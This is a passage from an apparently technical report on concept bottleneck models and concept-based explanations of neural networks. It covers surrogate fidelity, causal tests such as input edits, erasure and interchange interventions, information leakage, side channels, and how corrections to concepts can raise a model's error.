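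Training p to match the concept labels, as CME does with its probes, doesn't fully solve this problem, because even accurate concept values can carry a hidden message. Suppose we number 15 of the 112 bird traits from 1 to 15 in binary, then use exclusive-or to combine, digit by digit, the numbers of those marked present. If the true labels give 5 (0101), p can encode 12 (1100) by flipping trait 9 (1001), because 0101 and 1001 combine to 1100. In the same way, p can encode any number from 0 to 15 with at most one trait wrong. A second group of 15 traits can encode another such number, so the two groups together can carry 256 messages, enough for 200 species. This p is right about at least 110 of the 112 traits in every photograph, which is more than Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models averaged.

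Ordinary training is unlikely to find this particular code. A linear probe couldn't produce it and a linear q couldn't decode it, which is a good reason to keep both functions simple. A fidelity score therefore needs at least two other figures alongside it, one for how accurately p predicts the concept labels and one for how powerful p and q are. Kumar and Ahuja report the power of their q as a count of learned parameters and arithmetic operations. Their weighted sum has no learned parameters and takes 200 operations, while their version of the completeness score has a million learned parameters and takes 205 million.

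### A concept that only accompanies the cause

Even with simple functions and perfect labels, a surrogate can fit well merely because its concepts tend to occur together with whatever the network uses. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that classifies animals only by colour. Cats and dogs are equally common in the data, but nine out of ten cats are white and nine out of ten dogs are black. The table shows 100 such animals, with a surrogate whose only concept is "cat".

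| Animal | Number | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| white cat | 45 | A | A |
| black cat | 5 | B | A |
| white dog | 5 | A | B |
| black dog | 45 | B | B |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 90%, although the network ignores the species.

Yeh and colleagues contrast this kind of association with the causal concept effect, which is

E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

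Here "do" means setting the concept rather than observing it. If we count output A as 1 and B as 0, the average output is 0.9 for the cats in the table and 0.1 for the dogs, a difference of 0.8. But turning a white cat into a white dog doesn't change the output, so the causal effect of "cat" is 0. The causal effect of "white" is 1.

The fit also depends on what share of the cats and of the dogs are white. If half of the cats and half of the dogs were white, the same surrogate would match the network 50% of the time. If 90% of the cats were black and 90% of the dogs were white, it would match 10% of the time.

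Adding colour to the concept set solves the problem here, because the ten exceptional animals determine which concept q uses. This works only if someone thinks to include colour and the data contain exceptions.

### Long lists of concepts as a code

With hundreds of concepts, a surrogate can also fit well because the concept values together preserve most of the information in the activations, whatever the concepts are called. The random mixtures and strings of letters in earlier sections performed well for this reason.

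CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each class. Other researchers had improved its accuracy by adding descriptions written by a GPT language model to the class names. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that adding random words and characters instead worked about as well. This suggests that the meaning of the descriptions had little to do with the improvement. The random words didn't have to identify the classes by themselves, though, because the class names stayed in the text.

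Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that random concepts can replace meaningful ones in a common kind of concept bottleneck model. Suppose a network represents each image with d activations, and each of k "concepts" is a weighted sum of these with random weights. Take any linear classifier that works on the activations, with weights w. The best linear classifier that works on the random concepts imitates its score with an average squared error of at most

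λ<sub>max</sub> (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²  if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve this limit, and 512 remove the error entirely. The reason is that 512 independent weighted sums of 512 numbers are enough to solve for the numbers themselves.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many concepts a model uses for each class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. They compared a random concept layer with two other models. Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector, and an earlier model, LF-CBM, gets its concepts from a language model. The table shows accuracy with CLIP activations and an average of five concepts per class.

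| Concept layer | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 67.6% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

Without a tight limit on concepts per class, the random layer came close to the best accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five concepts per class, it fell well behind but still did much better than guessing, which would be right for 0.1% of ImageNet images. It probably beat guessing because training can choose the five most useful of 4,096 random concepts for each class. A concept set should therefore have to beat random concepts under the same limit, not just chance.

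The limit doesn't always separate random concepts from meaningful ones. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on the birds, five random concepts per class gave 68.9% accuracy, which was below VLG-CBM's 75.8% but above LF-CBM's 53.5%. The network's activations may already have separated the species so well that almost any mixture of those activations was informative.

Models without a limit on the number of concepts can also mislead people who see only the most important ones. Srivastava and colleagues took three earlier models trained on the birds and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed between 49% and 98% of the models' outputs. It changed only 0.12% of the outputs of VLG-CBM, which was trained with a limit of five.

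*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalised version of the measure, the number of contributing concepts. It also warns that a model can still pick up extra information if the concept labels depend on the class. VLG-CBM's labels do, since its detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's true class. (The next section covers such leakage.)

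### Editing the input

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something and see whether the output responds as the surrogate predicts. The most direct way is to change the concept in the input. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of restaurant reviews for this. They started with 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them, which gave 15,089 texts in total. Each edit changes what the review conveys about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Five people then rated each text on every aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and gave it an overall score from one to five stars.

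The test of an explanation has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original review and on the edited one, and subtract its first set of class scores from its second.
2. Make the same change to the concept values in the explanation, and compute the change in output that it predicts.
3. Measure the distance between the two changes.
4. Average this distance over all pairs of reviews.

For a concept surrogate, the error is the average of

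Dist(f(x′) − f(x), q(c′) − q(c))

where x′ is the edited review and c′ its concept values. In an illustration from the paper, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and readers give it four stars. After an edit makes the lobster terrible, they give it two. If a network's rating also fell by two stars but the surrogate predicted a fall of half a star, the error for this pair would be 1.5 stars.

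S-Learner, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, is what this report calls a concept surrogate. It is a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the four aspect ratings. Another method subtracts the average output for reviews that rate the food as bad from the average for reviews that rate it as good. That difference can be misleading in the same way as the 0.8 for "cat", because restaurants with good food may also tend to have good service. Only S-Learner and one other method were designed to control for the other concepts.

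Most of the methods did no better than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the aspect ratings that the edited review should have, and uses the network's output for that review as its prediction. Many explanations that seem reasonable therefore poorly predict how the network's output changes when a concept changes.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the network represents "food quality". A network that only counted positive and negative words would also lower its rating when "excellent lobster" became "terrible lobster". A harder test would use pairs that change the wording without changing the food rating, or change the food rating without using any obviously positive or negative words.

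People can also introduce unintended changes when they rewrite a text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, call human-written edits a costly and imperfect proxy. They start instead from an explicit causal model of how a text comes about. They set one concept, let the change affect any concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the resulting text. The measured effect therefore includes changes in those dependent concepts, whereas in CEBaB the other concepts are supposed to stay fixed. They tested explanation methods on five models, for tasks such as screening CVs and detecting diseases, and report that the methods still have substantial room for improvement.

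### Erasing a concept from the activations

Editing a photograph so that only one trait changes can be difficult, so researchers sometimes remove the concept inside the network instead. One common method, which Abraham and colleagues include in their comparison under the name INLP, relies on linear probes:

1. Train a probe to predict the concept from a layer's activations. The probe's weights define a direction v, scaled to length 1.
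2. Remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction: a′ = a − (a · v)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Run the later layers on the remaining activations and count how many outputs change. As a control, remove the same number of random directions.

If the outputs don't change, the later layers probably didn't need the concept, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. A change is harder to interpret when concepts are correlated. Suppose the activations of the animal network hold one number for colour and another for species, and the later layers use only colour. The first round removes the species number, and no outputs change. But colour still predicts the species of 90 of the 100 animals, so the procedure continues and removes colour too. The network now gives every animal the same output, which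 matches its original output for only 50 of them. Someone who saw only this final result would wrongly conclude that the network relied on species.

Stopping after the first round would have given the right answer here, but it isn't always safe, because a network may hold the same concept in several places and the later layers may use a copy that the first round left intact.

The waterbird experiment by Ghosh and colleagues was partly a test of this kind. Removing background information closed the gap between waterbirds over water and over land, which suggests that the network had relied on the background. But they also fine-tuned the network, so some of the change may have come from the extra training.

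Other methods set a concept's score to zero. CRAFT, a concept discovery method that Kumar and Ahuja tested, then rebuilds the activations from the remaining scores and measures how much the class score changes. Kumar and Ahuja object to such deletion and note that averaging over the concept's usual values would be more accurate but needs a great deal of computation. They also cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing how it behaved on unrealistic inputs. An erasure test that creates unrealistic activations could presumably be manipulated in the same way.

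### Swapping a concept between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a concept's representation with one from another input, so every value comes from a real example. For a concept surrogate, it works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on both and record the activations at one layer.
3. In the base's activations, replace the part that represents the concept with the corresponding part from the source.
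4. Run the later layers on the result and record the output.
5. Replace the same concept's value in the base's concept list with the source's value, and compute q's output from that list.

The share of pairs for which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the concept occupies certain directions in the activations, and P is the projection onto those directions, step 3 is

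a<sub>new</sub> = P a<sub>source</sub> + (I − P) a<sub>base</sub>

In the animal network, the surrogate that uses only "cat" predicts that the output will follow the source's species, but the network's output still follows the base's colour. If we pick the two animals independently, the surrogate's predictions match the network's output half the time, so its interchange accuracy is no better than chance despite its 90% fidelity. A surrogate that uses colour matches the network's output every time.

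Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether they show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural hypothesis is that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. An experiment can test this using a base input in which both pairs match and a source input in which the second pair doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's value for the intermediate concept "the second pair matches" with the source's value should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Researchers had earlier failed to find groups of individual units that behaved this way, but they found suitable directions after rotating the space of activations.

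Such tests usually require a researcher to write an algorithm that the network might be following and run it to get the expected answers. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the concept might be the position of the right option. If the base's right answer is its second option and the source's is its fourth, the language model should pick the base's fourth option after the swap. A variant of the method that sets the concept directly, without a source, produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases.

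This kind of control doesn't prove that the network normally uses those directions. Muratore and Mathis cite earlier work in which changing a set of directions affected the output through a pathway unrelated to the concept.

### When almost any network can pass

The swap in step 3 depends on a map that tells the researcher which part of the activations represents the concept. Researchers usually train this map so that swaps give the predicted outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, the test can be passed perfectly whatever algorithm the researcher proposes. Their theorem has five assumptions:

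- **The inputs are countable**, as texts and digital images are.
- **Every layer keeps all the information about the input**, so different inputs never produce the same activations.
- **Every layer can lead to every output**, given suitable activations.
- **The algorithm fits into the network**, in the sense that its steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- **The network solves the task**, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

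Roughly speaking, activations that identify the input contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after a swap. An unrestricted map can use this information to arrange the activations so that the later layers produce that output. The binary code at the start of this section works in much the same way, except that p writes the answer into the concepts in that case.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that this layer no longer held the intermediate results. But a flexible non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, and it reached over 80% even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

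Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Only the larger models had learned the task. The proposed algorithm finds the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the recipient. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

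The test is still somewhat informative in practice. One proposed algorithm for the task with pairs stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was just too small to find the match. In another experiment, when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, accuracy was low. A map that has only learned which answers to produce for familiar inputs is likely to fail in this way.

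Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and are even willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that most such maps explain little, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a map that fits only the original examples doesn't help with that. If a network really compares "same" with "same", it should still do so when arrows replace the faces in the examples, provided that it can tell the arrows apart. They cite work in which concepts found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task correctly.

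Others restrict the map. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, because a successful test with a more flexible map is weaker evidence. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance, so there is nothing to train. With these restrictions, researchers may miss concepts that a network uses but represents in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. In 2025, however, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable of this kind non-linearly.

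Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a general rule for choosing the map, and recommend deciding case by case. Their experiments do suggest two useful checks: repeating the test on a network with random weights, and testing on concept values that weren't used to train the map. If the random network does as well as the trained one, the result gives little evidence about what the network learned from training.

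### Using a surrogate that has passed only the fit test

A surrogate with high fidelity on new inputs can be useful even if nobody has tested whether the network uses the surrogate's concepts. It can predict the network's outputs for inputs similar to those in the test, even if the concepts are only correlated with the real causes of those outputs.

A good fit can also show a pattern in outcomes. If a surrogate that uses only an applicant's postcode matches a lender's network 90% of the time, and always giving the most common decision would match it much less often, then people from different postcodes are getting different decisions. That may matter to a regulator even if the network uses something correlated with postcode rather than the postcode itself.

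Researchers can also use such a surrogate to choose their next experiments, starting with edits to the concepts that have the largest weights. If the surrogate's fidelity drops on newer data, the relationship between the concepts and the outputs has changed, and it needs to be refitted.

A good fit doesn't show what an applicant would need to change to get a different decision. A model that uses only postcodes may closely imitate a loan network that uses income, but an applicant who moves house without earning more will still get the same decision from the network.

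## How does other information get past a layer of concepts?

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from its concept layer, but other information can still affect the output in two ways. It can travel inside the predicted concept values (leakage) or take a separate path around the concepts (a side channel). Leakage is usually an accident of training, whereas developers add side channels on purpose, mostly to recover accuracy.

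### How a score for "red wing" can give away the species

Suppose two equally common bird species differ mainly in their heads. Red wings occur in 62% of species A and 58% of species B. The concept predictor p can't detect the wings in these photographs, but it can recognise the species from the head. Its best estimate for "red wing" is therefore 0.62 for every bird of species A and 0.58 for every bird of species B.

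The true wing colour carries only about 0.001 bits of information about the species. Someone who guesses A for red wings and B otherwise will be right 52% of the time. The predicted probability carries a full bit, so if q receives it, q can be right every time by answering A when the probability is above 0.60 and B otherwise.

This code can arise without anyone designing it, because 0.62 and 0.58 are the correct probabilities. Joint training can make the problem worse, because it rewards p for anything that helps q, and changing a score from 0.60 to 0.62 barely affects the concept error.

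Rounding removes the signal here, since both numbers become "yes". Models that pass on only yes-or-no values are called hard, and models that pass on probabilities are called soft. Rounding doesn't always work, because a hard model can still make its concept mistakes in an informative pattern, like the hidden message in the previous section. Another remedy is independent training, where q is trained on the true labels and so never learns to read the code.

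Espinosa Zarlenga traces the discovery of leakage to two 2021 papers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that define it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that q can extract information about other concepts or the right answer from continuous concept scores. Leakage may also be why ELUDE's true labels reproduced so few of a bottleneck model's outputs.

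### Defining and detecting leakage

Researchers now usually define leakage using mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits that A provides about B. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the definitions of two forms:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; Y) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; Y)
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>)

Here Ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the predicted value of a concept, C<sub>i</sub> its true label, C<sub>j</sub> the true label of a different concept, and Y the right answer. The wing example is a case of task leakage, where the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0.001. In real models, the predicted values are continuous and often consist of many numbers per concept, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

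The definitions treat each concept separately, so they can miss information carried by several concepts together. For example, if two predicted values always match for species A and always differ for species B, the pair identifies the species even if neither value alone gives any information about it. The definitions also count only the information that the predictions add to the labels. If the labels themselves depend on the class, as VLG-CBM's do, information about the class can reach the output without counting as leakage.

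A simpler test compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy the true concepts allow, 0)

They applied it to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, using eight concepts such as "clothes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values, so the concepts alone are not enough to distinguish them. A classifier given only the true concept values can reach an accuracy of 60%.

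| Model | What q receives | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bottleneck model | probabilities | 91.2% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck model | yes-or-no values | 52.3% |
| Stochastic bottleneck model | yes-or-no values | 57.7% |
| CREAM, no side channel | probabilities, with restrictions | 57.1% |
| CREAM, with side channel | the same, plus a side channel | 92.4% |
| Ordinary network | – | 92.7% |

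The ordinary bottleneck model is 31 percentage points more accurate than the true concepts allow. As Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more of its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell to that limit, because the corrections overwrote the information that had leaked into the predictions.

In their own model, CREAM, a developer decides in advance which concepts each class may use, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "tops". Without this restriction, CREAM leaked by 30 points, and its concept accuracy fell from 99% to 96%. Making the model treat concepts such as "tops" and "shoes" as mutually exclusive reduced the leakage to 8 points. With the restriction, there was no measurable leakage. A single score for "tops" could still separate the three garments by taking a different range of values for each, but training didn't find this solution.

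The accuracy test works only if the concepts are insufficient for the task. On the bird dataset, the true species labels allow 100% accuracy, so Λ is zero no matter how much information a model leaks.

Shuffling the concept labels can test for leaks even when the concepts are sufficient to identify the species. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the species, so a model that used only that information would do no better than guessing. If the model still recognises the species, other information must be getting through. This shows that the model's design and training permit leaks, but it doesn't measure how much the original model leaked. A model trained on meaningful labels may encode less additional information in its scores.

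Preventing leakage need not reduce accuracy much when the concepts contain enough information for the task. Park (2026) compared soft and hard models on four datasets in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, and the hard ones were at most 1.3 points less accurate. Park's model passes on only yes-or-no values, and Park reports that it showed no leakage in experiments. It sorts images into latent classes, each representing a typical combination of concepts, so evidence for one concept changes the probabilities of the others. On the bird images, it was 72.4% accurate, compared with 67.5% for the soft model. But in the clothing experiment, the hard models were more than 30 points less accurate than the leaky one because the concepts lacked information that the task requires.

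### Adding a path around the concepts

If the missing information will reach the output anyway, a developer may prefer to give it a separate path, called a side channel. One part of the model predicts the concepts c, another computes extra information z from the input, and a third, q, computes the output from both. Debot and Marra show that many published models have this form, although their side channels look different.

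| Model | What the side channel provides | How the output uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept residual model | a list of unlabelled numbers | a neural network combines them with the concepts |
| Hybrid post-hoc bottleneck model | an extra score | the model adds it to the score from the concepts |
| Concept embedding model | two lists of numbers for each concept | the predicted concept value determines the mixture of the two |
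| Deep Concept Reasoner | a logic rule for each input | the model applies the rule to the concepts |
| Concept Memory Reasoner | a choice from a learned set of rules | the model applies the chosen rule to the concepts |

The concept embedding model is the least obvious case because it has no separate block of extra numbers. For each concept, it computes one list of numbers e⁺ to represent "present" and another, e⁻, to represent "absent". It then passes on

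ĉ e⁺ + (1 − ĉ) e⁻

where ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept. If a user sets "red wing" to 1, the model passes on e⁺ alone. But e⁺ depends on the photograph and may also describe the beak or the background, so the correction changes the concept and leaves the extra information in place.

Rules can also hide information. Suppose a Deep Concept Reasoner finds all five of its concepts present and produces the rule "answer yes if all five are present". The rule is easy to read, but a person can't tell why the model produced it instead of "answer yes if the first is present", which gives the same answer. The side channel could even produce the rule "always answer yes", in which case the concepts wouldn't affect the answer.

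Side channels often recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. In the clothing experiment, a side channel raised CREAM's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, almost as high as the ordinary network's. The side channel's values varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. So here the side channel seems to have supplied mainly information the concepts lacked.

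But the basic design doesn't require that. A single unit in the side channel could encode the right answer, and q could use none of the concepts. The concept predictions might still be accurate, so a user who looked only at them would see no sign of a problem. The language model Steerling-8B, covered in a later section, also has a residual of this general kind.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

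Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the model normally on an input and record its output.
2. Replace the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data.
3. Run q again with the same predicted concepts and the replacement value, and record the new output.
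4. Repeat this for many inputs and compute the share for which the two outputs agree.

If the outputs agree on 600 of 1,000 inputs, the score is 60%. In this report's terms, the version with the replacement value is a concept surrogate for the full model, and the SIS is its fidelity. A different surrogate might have higher fidelity. For example, the side channel may carry only the exclusive-or of two concepts, which a linear q can't compute. Removing the side channel then changes many outputs, even though the concepts contain all the information needed to predict them.

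Debot and Marra consider a low score appropriate in such cases. They object to an earlier completeness score based on mutual information because it can be perfect even if q ignores the concepts and relies entirely on one opaque unit, provided that the unit contains only information the concepts also contain. The earlier score measures how much information the side channel adds to the concepts, whereas the SIS measures how much the model uses the side channel.

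The SIS is an estimate from a sample, so it has a margin of error. Debot and Marra calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent inputs gives

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 inputs, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. They mistakenly state an interval of 58% to 62%, which would need roughly 4,600 inputs.

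Debot and Marra tested five models on two tasks. The first was to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is male, young or attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts. Those concepts don't suffice for the task. The second was the digit-addition task described earlier. The models trained only for accuracy had low scores. Even the concept residual and concept embedding models relied on their side channels for addition, although they could have solved it from the concepts alone.

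To discourage this, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training objective:

β × D(output with side channel, output without it)

D measures how different the two sets of output probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the faces, a stronger penalty raised the scores but lowered accuracy somewhat, so a developer can choose how to balance the two. The penalty also led models with a neural network as q to solve the addition task almost entirely from the concepts, as described earlier.

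The penalty can have very little effect on accuracy. On the face tasks, a linear model was right 84.9% of the time without the penalty and 84.8% with it. For judging whether a face was young, the penalty shifted many of the model's largest weights from unnamed side-channel units to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the penalty also responded more when a user corrected their concepts.

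The replacement value may account for some of the improvement in the scores. For models such as the concept residual model, Debot and Marra used the average side-channel value when there was no penalty and a value learned during training when there was one. The average may not resemble any real side-channel value, so q could behave strangely for reasons unrelated to how much it normally relies on the side channel.

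Kalampalikis and colleagues reduce reliance differently, by switching off the entire side channel at random during training. They measure the result with a score called Concept Channel Importance:

φ<sub>c</sub> / (φ<sub>c</sub> + φ<sub>z</sub>)

φ<sub>c</sub> and φ<sub>z</sub> are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel to the model's predictive performance, calculated with a variant of Shapley values. Switching the side channel off more often raised the score, and models with higher scores gained more accuracy from corrected concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as acceptable, which is lenient, since nearly half of the performance may still come from the side channel. When Debot and Marra tried a version of this training method on the faces, it raised the SIS by less than their own penalty did.

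### Is leakage always a problem?

Critics of leakage argue that it defeats the purpose of a concept layer. If the score for "red wing" also encodes the species, a person who sees a score of 0.62 can't tell what information q is using. Correcting the score may erase the hidden information and make the output worse. The hidden information may also be a shortcut, such as the background, that stops working on new data. Kalampalikis and colleagues add that concepts that only appear to explain the output can encourage misplaced trust.

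Espinosa Zarlenga replied to these objections in June 2026, starting from the fact that real concept sets are rarely complete. If the concepts leave out something the task requires, an accurate model has to get it from somewhere else, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. The useful question is then whether a model can carry extra information and still use its concepts properly.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that users change when they correct the concept and a remainder that they leave alone.

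- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder holds whatever the input X says about the answer beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** the part that users change holds what its own concept adds to the other concepts as a guide to the answer.

To encourage the first condition, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises the model for wrong outputs when every concept is set to its true value and the remainder is left unchanged. Minimising this term maximises I(Y; R | C), assuming that correcting concepts changes only the concept part and that q is flexible enough to represent the right probabilities.

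The main experiment used the Caltech birds dataset with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained bottleneck model, which should make little use of leakage, with a hybrid model that had a 500-unit side channel.

| | Independent model | Hybrid model with the new term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

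With the new term, the hybrid model's accuracy also rose as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more concepts. Without it, corrections had barely helped. Several other leaky models improved in the same way, and results were similar on four further tasks, including one with only nine animal concepts. Models that leak information through the concept scores were an exception, because correcting a score overwrites the leaked information. On the animal task, the new term made these models more accurate at first, but their accuracy fell as they received corrections.

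To check whether the hybrid model uses concepts in the same way as the independent one, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as the 4.5 for two independent models trained from different starting points. When the hybrid model was trained without the new term, only 2.0 matched.

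This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts, but weaker evidence that it uses little else. The comparison ignores the rest of the 522 weights per species, and 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. Holding the side channel constant and counting how many outputs change, as in the SIS, would be a more direct test.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers no direct method for meeting the second condition, but suggests that training meets it anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If corrections change a predictable set of units, the simplest solution is to keep the concept in those units and put other information elsewhere. To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the new term but no objective for predicting concepts. Whenever the term was computed, 22 of the network's units received the true concept values. After training, these units predicted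 their concepts moderately well, with an average ROC-AUC of 81%, and correcting them improved the network's accuracy.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if concepts are missing, the remaining ones can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. But if a hard bottleneck model has no side channel, its outputs depend only on its predicted concepts, so those concepts account for every output, including the wrong ones. They can't account for the right answer when that depends on missing concepts. Users who want to know how a model reached its decision therefore have a reason to prefer the model without leakage, while those who want accurate answers and a way to correct them have a reason to prefer the leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability.

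### When a correction makes the output worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They prove that correcting a concept can increase a model's error by any amount, even if its leakage meets the localisation condition exactly and comes as close as we like to meeting the sufficiency condition.

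For example, a model estimates a bird's weight from its wing colour, which is a concept, and its beak length, which reaches q through the side channel. The four kinds of bird are equally common.

| | Short beak | Long beak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Brown wing** | 10 g | 50 g |
| **Red wing** | 51 g | 11 g |

In 10% of photographs, bad lighting makes the model misread both traits. It then mistakes a brown-winged bird with a short beak for a red-winged bird with a long one, and estimates 11 g instead of 10 g. If a user corrects the wing color to brown, the side channel still encodes a long beak, so the estimate rises to 50 g. Correcting the wing color likewise raises the error from 1 g to 40 g for the other three kinds of bird.

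The user's correction was accurate, and the model now has one more trait right than before. But q had learned to work with pairs of readings that are either both right or both wrong, and the correction produced a mixed pair. Verghese and colleagues think that real models fail for a similar reason, because a correction changes the concepts but not the side channel. They note that this can also happen without a side channel, if a user corrects one concept but not others that depend on it.

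Espinosa Zarlenga's training term considers only the case where a user has corrected every concept. But a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a user will probably check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested the effect of correcting only some of the concepts. They made 80 sets of 50 concepts for the Caltech birds and trained hybrid models on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded whether the average error ever rose above its starting level.

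With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91% of the orders, the error was above its starting level at some point. Verghese and colleagues then added a second term:

average of max(error after one more correction − error before it, 0)

Each training step picks a random set of concepts that the user has already corrected, plus one more to correct, and penalises the model if that last correction increases the error. This reduced the share of correction orders with a harmful stage from 91% to 51%, and the average worst increase in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The models named the right species for about 78% of photographs with or without the added terms.

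These percentages make the problem look larger than it is because they count even a tiny rise in error. In models trained without either term, correcting all 50 concepts increased the error by 0.0198 on average, almost four times the worst increase of 0.0054. Still, about half of the orders contain a harmful stage even with both terms, so a user can't assume that each correction will help. Harm was also greater for concept sets that left more of the task unexplained, which is where developers have the most reason to add a side channel.

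### Side channels that respond to corrections

In the bird weights example, the model's predictions for the wing and the beak are wrong in the same photographs, so a user's correction to the wing is evidence that the beak may be wrong too. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can use this kind of evidence.

For each input, the model predicts a score for every concept and for every unit of the side channel, which they call the residual. It also predicts how uncertain each score is and how the scores vary together, treating them all as one multivariate normal distribution. With one concept and one residual unit, a correction changes the expected residual score as follows:

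new residual = old residual + (covariance / concept variance) × (corrected concept score − old concept score)

Suppose the score for "red wing" is −1, the correction raises it to 3, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The expected residual score then rises by 2. If the covariance is zero, the expected residual score stays the same. The model turns all the scores into yes-or-no values before passing them to q. Its training includes a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's term.

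Marcou and colleagues tested it on the birds with 22 concepts and on a set of animal photographs with nine. The table shows accuracy before any corrections, except in the last row, where a linear classifier receives the true concept values.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard bottleneck model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck model, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
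| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier, true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

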